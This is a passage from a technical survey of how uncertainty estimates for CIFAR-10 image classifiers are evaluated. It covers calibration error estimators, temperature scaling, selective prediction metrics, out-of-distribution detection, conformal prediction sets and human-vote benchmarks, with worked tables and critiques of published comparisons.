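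Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on classifiers for tabular data, with labels drawn from known probabilities so that the true calibration error was known. With two classes, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error. ECE with equal-mass bins was statistically tied with it for accuracy, and estimators that reuse the data ranked eight models better. V-ECE had a clear advantage in measuring all classes at once, where the existing alternative, based on kernel smoothing, overestimated the error in 99% of trials. At the reported speeds, 10,000 predictions would take 16 to 26 seconds on a laptop. For the predicted class on CIFAR-10, these results give little reason to abandon equal-mass bins, provided that the tester also calculates how much error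 chance would produce. For all ten classes, V-ECE looks like the better choice, although the tests included no image classifiers.

Some of the difficulty remains whichever estimator is used, because the absolute calibration error has no unbiased estimator. Berta and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a network always outputs a confidence of 0.5 and its true accuracy is $\theta$, so its calibration error is $|\theta - 0.5|$. The average value of any estimate based on $n$ labels is a polynomial in $\theta$. No polynomial can equal $|\theta - 0.5|$ for every $\theta$, because that function has a sharp corner at 0.5 and polynomials are smooth.

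*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a stronger result for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. Without assumptions about the data, no estimator of it is uniformly consistent. If the network's confidences can take any value in a small range around $c$, then for every estimator and every sample size there is some distribution of the data for which the estimate is off by at least $c(1-c)/2$ on average, which is 0.125 at $c = 0.5$. This is because images almost never share exactly the same confidence. If the network were always right at 0.9001, always wrong at 0.9002 and so on, a sample would look just like one from a network with a steady mixture of right and wrong answers.

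The problem goes away under the mild assumption that accuracy doesn't jump around wildly as confidence changes. Chatterjee and Barber use this assumption to justify rankECE, an estimator with no bins or settings. It sorts the predictions by confidence, computes $a_i - \hat p_i$ for each, multiplies each value by its neighbour's and averages the products. In a calibrated network, the signs of neighbouring values are unrelated, so the products cancel on average. Where the network is overconfident, neighbouring values both tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive.

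### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling. With CIFAR-10, a tester could fit and apply the temperature $T$ as follows:

1. Set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and train the network on the rest.
2. Run the trained network on the 5,000 images and store the logits $z_i$.
3. Find the $T > 0$ that minimises the log loss of the probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)$ on those images.
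4. Divide the logits of every test image by this $T$ before applying softmax.

An overconfident network gets a $T$ above 1, which moves its probabilities closer together, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. For the earlier cat photograph, $T = 1.5$ lowers the confidence from 0.65 to 0.47. The predicted class is still cat, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change which one is largest. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and any change in log loss comes only from the probabilities.

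Step 2 needs images that the network hasn't trained on. A network often classifies all its training images correctly, and then every reduction in $T$ improves the log loss on them by pushing the probability of the correct class closer to 1. The fitted temperature would head towards zero and make the overconfidence worse. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with an optimiser called Muon and found that ECE dropped almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images.

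Gillis and Trappenberg describe temperature scaling as a strong baseline with little overhead. It uses some training data and very little computation. If a new method beats an uncorrected network but loses to a temperature-scaled one, the user would have been better off with temperature scaling, which only divides the network's logits by one fitted number. For a fair comparison, the new method should get a fitted temperature as well.

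A single temperature can't correct a network that is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.6, because the two errors need corrections in opposite directions. A network that is well calibrated on ordinary test images can also be poorly calibrated on corrupted ones. Using CIFAR-10H, Dogah (2026) found in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* that a temperature fitted to single labels matches the split of human votes less well than one fitted to the votes themselves. Changing the temperature can also alter attribution maps that explain a probability instead of a logit.

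### Recent comparisons on CIFAR-10

Zhao and colleagues applied a dozen corrections to ResNet-50 networks from five random seeds, fitting each correction on 5,000 held-out images. The table shows some of the results.

| Correction | ECE, equal-width bins | ECE, equal-mass bins | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09% | 3.09% | 0.20 |
| Histogram binning | 0.99% | 2.35% | 0.40 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.69% | 1.54% | 0.17 |
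| Parameterized temperature scaling | 0.69% | 0.71% | 0.16 |
| UMNN | 0.66% | 0.74% | 0.15 |
| InvLT | 0.60% | 0.61% | 0.15 |

Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on the held-out images. It has a lower ECE than temperature scaling when ECE is computed the usual way, but a higher ECE with equal-mass bins, and it doubles the log loss of the uncorrected networks. The usual ECE alone is therefore not enough to choose a correction. The log loss likely rises because a class that never occurred in some bin gets a probability at or near zero, which adds a large loss when a test image belongs to that class.

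The last three methods in the table keep the predicted class and are more flexible than temperature scaling. The parameterized version computes a separate temperature for each image from its logits. UMNN and InvLT, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, pass every logit through the same fitted curve. All three have roughly half the ECE of temperature scaling, a reduction of about one percentage point, and slightly lower log loss. This is reasonable evidence that one temperature isn't quite enough for these networks. The ranking of the three methods is much less certain. Zhao and colleagues chose the settings of the tunable methods by their ECE on the calibration images, which gives those methods an advantage over temperature scaling, which has no settings to choose.

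Training choices can matter as much as these corrections. Morosini and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 for a fixed number of steps with different optimisers. With plain stochastic gradient descent, test accuracy was 75.2% and ECE was 8.1%. With SAM, an optimiser that favours weights where small changes do little harm, accuracy was 85.0% and ECE was 2.0%. Their training objective, CalMO, cut ECE from 6.5% to 1.9% with the Muon optimiser, but only from 2.0% to 1.7% with SAM, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The main comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, so it can't show whether CalMO works better.

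VOLTA, a classifier that compares an image's features with one learned prototype for each class, has the largest advantage in recent work. Ray and Srivastava (2026) report an average ECE of 0.010 over three seeds, against 0.027 for temperature scaling and 0.019 for Monte Carlo dropout. The gap of 1.7 percentage points between VOLTA and temperature scaling is well above what chance would produce on 10,000 images. But VOLTA takes its features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, while the standard baselines are small convolutional networks trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The better features could account for the whole gap. A fair control would train an ordinary final layer on the same pretrained features and apply temperature scaling.

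The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The abstract says the baselines have ECEs between 0.044 and 0.102, but five of the nine baselines in the main results table are below 0.044. In the experiments that remove one component at a time, the "full" model has an ECE of 0.0244, close to the temperature-scaling baseline's 0.0268. One variant without the adaptive temperature does better, at 0.0072.

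VOLTA's advantage is much smaller on proper scores. Its log loss is 0.391, against 0.410 for temperature scaling and 0.395 for SWAG. SWAG averages predictions over several sets of weights sampled around the end of training. It has a better Brier score than VOLTA, 0.189 against 0.195, despite an ECE nine times as high. VOLTA ends with temperature scaling, but Ray and Srivastava describe no such step for SWAG. Fitting a temperature might remove much of SWAG's calibration error and improve its log loss.

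### Calibrated but useless

A program that ignores the image and gives every class a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10. Whichever class it predicts, it is right on exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so its 10% accuracy matches its confidence and its ECE is zero. It also meets the stricter condition for all ten classes. The table compares it with three imaginary networks. Each gives every image the same confidence, divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes, and spreads its mistakes equally over those classes.

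| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 10% | 0.10 | 0% | 2.303 | 0.900 |
| Network A | 90% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.545 | 0.189 |
| Network B | 95% | 0.95 | 0% | 0.308 | 0.097 |
| Network C | 95% | 0.99 | 4% | 0.350 | 0.099 |

The blind guess does badly on both proper scores because they measure more than calibration. The average score is the sum of the calibration error and the error that remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities. The remaining error is large when the predictions don't separate the classes. The blind guess has zero calibration error, so its entire log loss of 2.303 comes from failing to tell one image from another.

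A lower log loss does not prove better calibration, because log loss also depends on accuracy. Networks A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B's log loss is 0.237 lower because B is right more often. Network C is overconfident by 4 points and still has a lower log loss than A. A new uncertainty method that raises accuracy will usually improve log loss too, whether or not it improves calibration.

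Comparing scores before and after a correction separates the two effects. In this simplified case, temperature scaling would turn C's probabilities into B's and reduce the log loss from 0.350 to 0.308, so C's calibration error, measured in log loss, is 0.042. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ranks correction methods by such improvements in proper scores, using nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Smooth corrections generally did better than those based on bins, which is consistent with histogram binning's poor log loss on CIFAR-10. To compare two different networks, a tester can fit a temperature for each and report the log loss before and after. The drop shows roughly how much miscalibration one temperature can remove, and the remaining difference between the networks comes mostly from how well they separate the classes.

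## Testing whether uncertainty flags errors and unfamiliar images

To find a network's mistakes, a user needs an uncertainty score that is higher for the mistakes than for the correct answers. Even perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't help if it is the same for every image.

Researchers test uncertainty scores on three tasks: ranking a classifier's errors, choosing which images it should decline to classify, and detecting out-of-distribution images, which come from a source or class the training data didn't cover.

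### Ranking the classifier's own errors

The usual measure is the error AUROC, which a tester computes as follows:

1. Run the trained network on the test images and mark each prediction right or wrong.
2. Compute an uncertainty score for each prediction, such as one minus the confidence.
3. Pair every wrong prediction with every right one and find the share of pairs in which the wrong one has the higher score, counting ties as half.

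A random score gets an error AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The error AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing every confidence into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 without changing the order would ruin the calibration but leave the error AUROC the same.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 that misclassified 708 of the CIFAR-10 test images. Softmax confidence and entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, both had an error AUROC of 0.923. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over several classes, and only 8 of the 708 mistakes were among the 5,000 predictions with the lowest entropy. The distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class had an error AUROC of only 0.822, and adding it to a combination of confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. However, when Gogulapati read both combinations as probabilities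 of error, the one with the distance was better calibrated, with a lower ECE.

All such results depend on few mistakes, 500 for a network with 95% accuracy and 100 for one with 99%. If the mistakes are spread through the ranking as in Gogulapati's network, an error AUROC near 0.92 is uncertain by about ±0.01 with 500 mistakes and ±0.02 with 100.

Two scores for the same network are easier to compare, because they rank the same mistakes. Gogulapati drew 2,000 random resamples of the test images and recomputed the difference between scores each time. Entropy outperformed confidence by 0.0003, with a 95% interval that included zero. Adding the distance reduced performance by 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049. These intervals reflect only the choice of test images. Gogulapati trained a single network, so the effect could differ in another training run.

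Comparisons between networks are harder to interpret. A network with 97% accuracy may avoid the easily flagged errors that a network with 93% accuracy makes, so its remaining errors are harder to detect. Its error AUROC could then be lower even if its uncertainty score is just as good.

### Declining uncertain images

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its uncertainty is below some threshold. The share of images it answers is the coverage, and the share of those answers that are wrong is the selective risk. The tester sorts the $N$ predictions from most to least confident and counts the errors $e_k$ among the first $k$. Plotting the risk $e_k/k$ against the coverage $k/N$ gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, the AURC, is the average risk:

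$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_k}{k}.$$

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a generalised version, the AUGRC, which divides by all $N$ images instead of only the accepted ones:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_k}{N}.$$

It is the share of all images that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over thresholds. Lower is better for both measures.

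They can disagree about which method is better. Suppose a classifier gets three of six images right, and methods A and B rank the same six predictions differently. Each row of the table adds one more accepted prediction, starting with the most confident.

| Accepted | A: newest answer | A: errors so far | A: risk | B: newest answer | B: errors so far | B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 1 | 1.00 | right | 0 | 0.00 |
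| 2 | right | 1 | 0.50 | wrong | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 0.33 | right | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0.25 | wrong | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | wrong | 2 | 0.40 | wrong | 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | wrong | 3 | 0.50 | right | 3 | 0.50 |

Averaging the risks gives an AURC of 0.50 for A and 0.41 for B, so B looks better. The running error counts add up to 9 for A and 10 for B, and dividing by 36 gives an AUGRC of 0.25 for A and 0.28 for B, which favors A. The error AUROC is also better for A, which correctly orders six of the nine pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, compared with five for B.

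A has a worse AURC because of one confident mistake. *UtilityBench* (2026) shows that AURC is a weighted sum over the errors, where an error at rank $j$ has weight $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=j}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an error at rank 1 counts as much as 93 errors at rank 9,000 under AURC, compared with 10 under AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues found such a reversal on CIFAR-10. One of their networks, trained to set aside some probability for abstaining, had higher accuracy and a better error ranking than a network with Monte Carlo dropout, but the dropout network had the better AURC. A handful of confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images caused the reversal. AURC puts the most weight on the test images with the least trustworthy labels, which is a good reason to prefer AUGRC on this dataset.

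Neither area measures uncertainty alone. On a large test set, with accuracy $a$,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

A network with 93% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.92 has an AUGRC of 0.0077, while one with 95% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0060. The second network has the better (lower) AUGRC even though it ranks its errors less well. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) warns that AURC mixes accuracy and uncertainty in the same way. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) rescales AURC so that a perfect ranking of the same predictions scores 0 and a random one scores 1. This helps, but the rescaled score still gives extra weight to confident errors. The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy and error AUROC alongside AUGRC.

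A user also has to choose a threshold, and held-out images can be used to guarantee a limit on its error rate. Gogulapati fixed a list of candidate thresholds in advance and counted the errors among the predictions each one accepted on 1,000 labelled images. Gogulapati then used a standard formula to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from each count, made stricter to allow for comparing 315 rules, and chose the threshold that accepted the most images with a limit of at most 5%. With entropy as the score, this threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong. With only 250 labelled images, the share accepted fell to 70.8%. The guarantee holds only if future images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

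### Altered images

CIFAR-10-C, the set of corrupted test images, shows how uncertainty methods perform when image quality drops. The tester trains the network on clean images, fits any temperature on clean held-out images, and then runs the unchanged network on the corrupted ones. Results should appear separately for each severity level, because an average hides the level at which a method fails. The corruptions must stay out of training and tuning. If the network has trained on blurred images, for example, blurred test images no longer test it on an unfamiliar kind of damage.

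Tests on corrupted images should check whether confidence falls along with accuracy and whether errors still have higher uncertainty than correct answers. A good score does not have to flag every corrupted image. If the model still labels a slightly brightened truck correctly, high confidence is appropriate.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested 20-layer ResNets on 16 types of corruption at five severities. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption got worse. Temperature scaling had a low ECE on mildly corrupted images, but its ECE rose steeply on badly corrupted ones. Deep ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the lowest ECE on severely corrupted ones, and five networks were enough for most of the gain.

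To test whether an ensemble's advantage comes simply from having more weights than a single network, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer. These did no better than the ordinary networks under medium or severe corruption. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the larger networks have nearly as many weights as an ensemble of five, but far fewer than the ensemble of ten used in the main results.

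Later work has complicated the earlier findings without overturning them. The table shows some of Traub and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with AUGRC multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over five runs.

| Score | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary network | 4.93 | 67.9 |
| Confidence with Monte Carlo dropout | 4.56 | 60.4 |
| Entropy of a network trained to abstain | 4.09 | 62.9 |

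The network trained to abstain was best on clean images, but dropout beat it on corrupted ones, so ranking methods on clean images can't replace testing them on corrupted ones. Part of dropout's lead may come from its higher accuracy, which also improves AUGRC.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many versions of adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it. The tests used clean, attacked and corrupted images. Several versions raised accuracy under attack but made the uncertainty ranking worse, so the network made more mistakes with high confidence, which a threshold would let through. Methods that make a network more robust therefore still need a separate test of their uncertainty estimates.

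### Foreign images

To test out-of-distribution detection, the tester mixes CIFAR-10 test images with images from another dataset, computes an uncertainty score for each image, and uses the AUROC to measure how well the scores separate the two groups. Whether the classifier labels the CIFAR-10 images correctly doesn't matter here.

How well uncertainty flags unfamiliar images depends heavily on the dataset they come from. Far sets, such as the house numbers of SVHN or the handwritten digits of MNIST, look very different from CIFAR-10. They can be too easy to prove much. MNIST is greyscale, so a program that only checked for colour would separate it from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Near sets contain similar photographs of other things. CIFAR-100 is a near set with a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 left out.

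Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set out the protocol that most recent papers follow. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs from 200 classes. The far sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365, a collection of scenes. The protocol addresses two common faults:

- **Overlapping content.** Some images in the other datasets show things that belong to CIFAR-10's classes. A detector that treats a cat from Tiny ImageNet as an ordinary cat is right, but the test counts it as a miss. If a tenth of the foreign images were of this kind, even an ideal detector would get an AUROC of only 0.95. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.
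- **Tuning on the test source.** Many detectors have adjustable settings, and earlier papers chose them with images from the test datasets. A detector tuned on house numbers may be good at finding house numbers and little else. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for tuning, the latter from 20 classes that don't appear in the test.

Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) include the same splits in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a free software library that also computes the main calibration and selective prediction scores.

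The table gives recent CIFAR-10 results from *BootOOD* (2025) for the first two methods and from *AOE* (2026) for the other two.

| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHE | 80.8% | 86.5% | 95.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.7% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| AOE-Jt | 95.6% | 97.0% | 94.8% |

SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class, and the nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to the closest training images. Neither method changes how the network is trained. Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images, and AOE-Jt is a recent refinement of it.

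The lead of outlier exposure may be partly an artefact of OpenOOD's training outliers, which share no classes with the test sets but come from the same family of images as Tiny ImageNet. *RankOOD* (2025) lists separate results for networks trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as the near sets. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet but only 76.7% on CIFAR-10, below the 78.5% of plain softmax confidence. The network had probably learned to recognise the look of Tiny ImageNet pictures rather than unfamiliar objects in general. If the same happened in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the near average of 94.8% would combine nearly 100% on Tiny ImageNet with about 90% on CIFAR-100. Separate results for each dataset are therefore more informative than averages.

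*RankOOD* also shows that far sets are not always easier to detect than near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far sets.

Scores from pretrained networks warrant particular caution because the test images may not be unfamiliar to them. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 100.0% on MNIST and 91.8% on CIFAR-100 using CLIP, but CLIP was trained on captioned web images and has very likely learned what digits and pickup trucks look like.

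A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When outlier exposure is set to catch 95% of the near images, it also flags 19.8% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images were foreign, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 1,960 false ones.

Errors and foreign images often need different scores to detect them. In *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) compared softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class centre, allowing for the spread of the features. Softmax confidence did well only at detecting errors, and the distance only at detecting foreign images. The distance can flag a picture of a house number that the network labels confidently, but it may miss an ambiguous picture of a cat or dog whose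 features are close to those of the training images. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey finds that single networks built to measure such distances are among the best at detecting foreign images and need far less computation than an ensemble, but this doesn't show that they rank errors well.

A user who needs to flag both errors and unfamiliar images can set a threshold on each of two scores. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes a version of AURC for this that uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk at each level of coverage. It can never be worse than the ordinary AURC of one of the scores, because the options include using a single threshold. Comparing it with another method's ordinary AURC would therefore be unfair.

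### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of classes instead of a number. An ambiguous photograph might get the set {cat, dog} and a clear one just {cat}. The simplest version works with any trained classifier:

1. Choose a coverage target, such as 90%, and hold out 1,000 labelled images.
2. For each of them, compute one minus the probability that the network gives to the true class.
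3. Sort these values and take the 901st smallest as the limit $q$.
4. For a new image, include every class whose probability is at least $1-q$.

Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the true class, not the share of images that get an answer. If the new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, coverage is at least 90% on average, even for a poor network. It varies by about one percentage point with the choice of 1,000 images, so a measured 89% is within the expected range. A method that ignores the image can also reach 90% by listing nearly all the classes, so the useful comparison is the average set size at equal coverage.

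A 90% target is too low for an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier. Every nonempty prediction set contains the most probable class, so if a classifier is right on 95% of images, sets containing only that class have 95% coverage. To bring coverage down to 90%, the procedure must return empty sets for at least 5% of all images, even though the classifier gets those images right. The average set size may then fall below one, which looks precise but means that some images have no predicted class. A 99% target avoids this because the sets must then include the true class for most of the images that the classifier gets wrong.

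Average coverage can also hide uneven coverage. Gogulapati's network recognised 97.1% of automobiles but only 83.7% of cats, and sets built on such a network could cover automobiles much more often than cats. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested how evenly four conformal methods spread their coverage, using datasets with many human votes per item. On one dataset, the method described above and an alternative called APS both had 90% coverage. APS had larger sets, averaging 1.82 classes instead of 1.46, but they contained at least 90% of the human votes for 79% of the items, compared with 74% for the other method.

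### Better uncertainty or better predictions

*probly* is a software package for uncertainty methods, and Hofman and colleagues also used it for a broad benchmark. The CIFAR-10 part of the benchmark covers active learning, in which the network's outputs determine which images people label next. Each ResNet-18 started with 1,000 labelled images. In each of nine rounds, it trained on all the labels so far, and then labels were added for the 1,000 images on which it was most uncertain. A good uncertainty score should pick informative images, so that accuracy rises faster.

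Ensembles that chose images by their own uncertainty clearly beat a single network that chose the images with the smallest gap between its two highest probabilities. When Hofman and colleagues gave the ensembles randomly chosen images instead, the ensembles still matched the single network. This comparison with random choice showed that most of the ensembles' advantage came from predicting better, not from choosing images better.

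A similar control for selective prediction is to keep the ensemble's answers fixed and rank them twice, once by the ensemble's uncertainty and once by one member's confidence in those answers. Accuracy is the same both times, so any difference in AUGRC comes from the ranking.

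## Testing uncertainty against human disagreement

CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, showing which images people find ambiguous. Many researchers use it as the reference for aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from the image itself.

The share of votes for each class gives a probability distribution $q$, and its entropy measures how much people disagreed. The entropy is zero if all 51 people choose cat, 0.92 if 30 choose cat, 15 dog and 6 bird, and at most 2.30 for ten classes. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of only 0.17 over the test set, which is about the entropy of an image that 49 people call a cat and two call a dog. An uncertainty method's score is the correlation between two rankings of the images, one by the method's aleatoric estimate and the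 other by vote entropy.

### What the votes measure

Vote entropy is an imperfect measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which is meant to be irreducible. People disagree partly because the images are so small, and a sharper photograph of the same animal would settle many of the disagreements. The measure still suits a network that receives the same 1,024 pixels, because the uncertainty is irreducible at that resolution.

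Some of the disagreement comes from participants' mistakes rather than ambiguous images. Peterson and colleagues asked people to be quick as well as accurate, and the average participant took about 15 minutes to label 200 images, or 4.5 seconds per image. Participants could miss two of roughly ten attention checks and still have their responses included. One mistaken click among 51 gives a clear image an entropy of 0.10, more than half the mean for the whole dataset. If 1% of clicks were mistakes, 40% of clear images would have at least one dissenting vote.

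People can also lack knowledge. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) argues that this matters little for everyday objects such as cars and airplanes, but concedes that votes measure only total uncertainty. Votes also don't record how sure each participant was. If half the participants are sure they see a cat and half are sure they see a dog, the result looks the same as if everyone had guessed between the two.

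People agree completely on many images, which all tie at zero entropy, so even an ideal method can't reach a rank correlation of 1. Nobody knows how high it could get. Mucsányi and colleagues also tried a coarser test, in which a method only has to separate unanimous images from disputed ones. The order of the methods on CIFAR-10 stayed the same except for Monte Carlo dropout. A good score on CIFAR-10H probably reflects a method's ability to detect disagreement much more than its ability to measure how strong the disagreement is.

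### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The standard formula for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty needs several predictions for the same image. For an ensemble of $M$ networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$, it is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

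where $H$ is the entropy. The aleatoric part is the expected entropy, meaning the average doubt within each network. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It is zero when all the networks make the same prediction and grows as they diverge. Hofman and colleagues apply the same formula to ensembles of ten.

The table works through the formula for two ensembles of two networks each, with probabilities for cat and dog.

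| Ensemble | First network | Second network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Confident disagreement | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so the total is the same, and the formula attributes it to opposite causes.

For most images, which fall between these extremes, the two parts tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two networks' cat logits differ by 1, while their dog logits are equal. If their average prediction is 50/50, the aleatoric part is 0.663 and the epistemic part is 0.030. If both networks strongly favour cat, with logit leads of 4.5 and 3.5 over dog, the aleatoric part is 0.096 and the epistemic part is 0.002. The logits differ by the same amount in both cases, but the softmax turns this into a smaller difference in probability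 when both networks are confident, so an ambiguous image raises the epistemic part as well as the aleatoric part.

### Nineteen methods on thirteen tasks

To measure how serious this problem is in practice, Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and compared them on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The tasks included ranking errors, selective prediction, calibration, matching human votes and detecting corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, they tuned the settings for each method and averaged the results over five seeds, training a Wide ResNet, which is a convolutional network with extra filters in each layer.

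Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and evidential networks, produce a spread of predictions to which the formula applies. The other seven output an uncertainty score directly. For the twelve, the benchmark compared up to fourteen ways of turning the predictions into a score and used the best for each task, which gives these methods some advantage over those with only one score.

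Mucsányi and colleagues call two uncertainty estimates disentangled if each follows its own source of uncertainty and is nearly unrelated to the other source. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods, which means they put the images in almost the same order and a user gains little from having both. On ImageNet, the correlation was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods.

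Some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images can also be the ones a network has learned least about. To estimate how much, the benchmark correlated the entropy of the human votes with each method's epistemic estimate, which came from a closely related formula. The highest correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.39, for SWAG. The correlation between SWAG's two parts was above 0.99.

The true limit is probably higher than 0.39, since slips and ties weaken any correlation with the votes. On ImageNet the corresponding figure was 0.45, but almost all methods had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with vote entropy, even with their best score for that task. An epistemic estimate with a correlation of 0.45 thus tracks the votes about as well as any method does.

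There is better evidence that the formula is at fault. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The network's uncertainty matched the votes about as well as other methods did, and the Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting corrupted images, so the data don't force the two kinds of estimate to be strongly correlated. The distance had an advantage, though, because its detector was trained on images with the same level of corruption as the test images. Its lead disappeared when the corruption was one level higher.

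Aleatoric estimates can also fall when training data is added, although more data should reduce only epistemic uncertainty. When Mucsányi and colleagues increased the training set from 10% of CIFAR-10 to all of it, the deep ensemble's average epistemic part fell from 0.161 to 0.037, and its aleatoric part fell from 0.235 to 0.084. Networks trained on little data can all make similarly uncertain predictions for the same image. Because the predictions agree, the formula attributes the uncertainty to ambiguity in the image rather than to the lack of data.

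### The same methods on ImageNet

The benchmark also shows how poorly rankings on CIFAR-10 predict rankings on larger images. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings for six of the thirteen tasks.

| Task | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Calibration (ECE) | 0.610 |
| Selective prediction | 0.531 |
| Ranking errors (AUROC) | 0.515 |
| Detecting corrupted images (AUROC) | 0.368 |
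| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Matching vote entropy | 0.084 |

Nine of the thirteen correlations were 0.5 or lower, and on nine tasks the best method on CIFAR-10 was not the best on ImageNet. SWAG, for example, was among the best at matching human votes on CIFAR-10 but did worse than an ordinary network on ImageNet.

Image size is only one possible cause of the low correlations. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, while the ImageNet networks had a different architecture and were pretrained on ImageNet. The two sets of human labels also came from different procedures. On CIFAR-10, most methods had an error AUROC within 0.02 of an ordinary network's, so small random differences can reorder them. The low correlations are a good reason not to choose a method for large images by its rank on CIFAR-10, but they don't prove that the methods work differently on large images.

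The two datasets differ more clearly on corrupted images. On ImageNet, the most severe corruption cut accuracy to less than 25%, but the error AUROC hardly changed, so uncertainty still separated right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, the error AUROC fell along with accuracy. Calibration stayed stable on ImageNet under mild corruption but got much worse on CIFAR-10 for some methods, including the ordinary network. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much wider range of training images may prevent these declines. If so, a method that makes uncertainty more robust on CIFAR-10-C may be fixing a weakness that a network trained on more varied images doesn't have.

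### Newer tests of the split

The benchmark had no direct measure of epistemic uncertainty and used the detection of corrupted images as a substitute. Paplhám and colleagues instead derive one from the votes. They treat the vote distribution $q$ as the best possible prediction and compute how much worse the network's prediction $p$ does. With log loss, this regret is

$$\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

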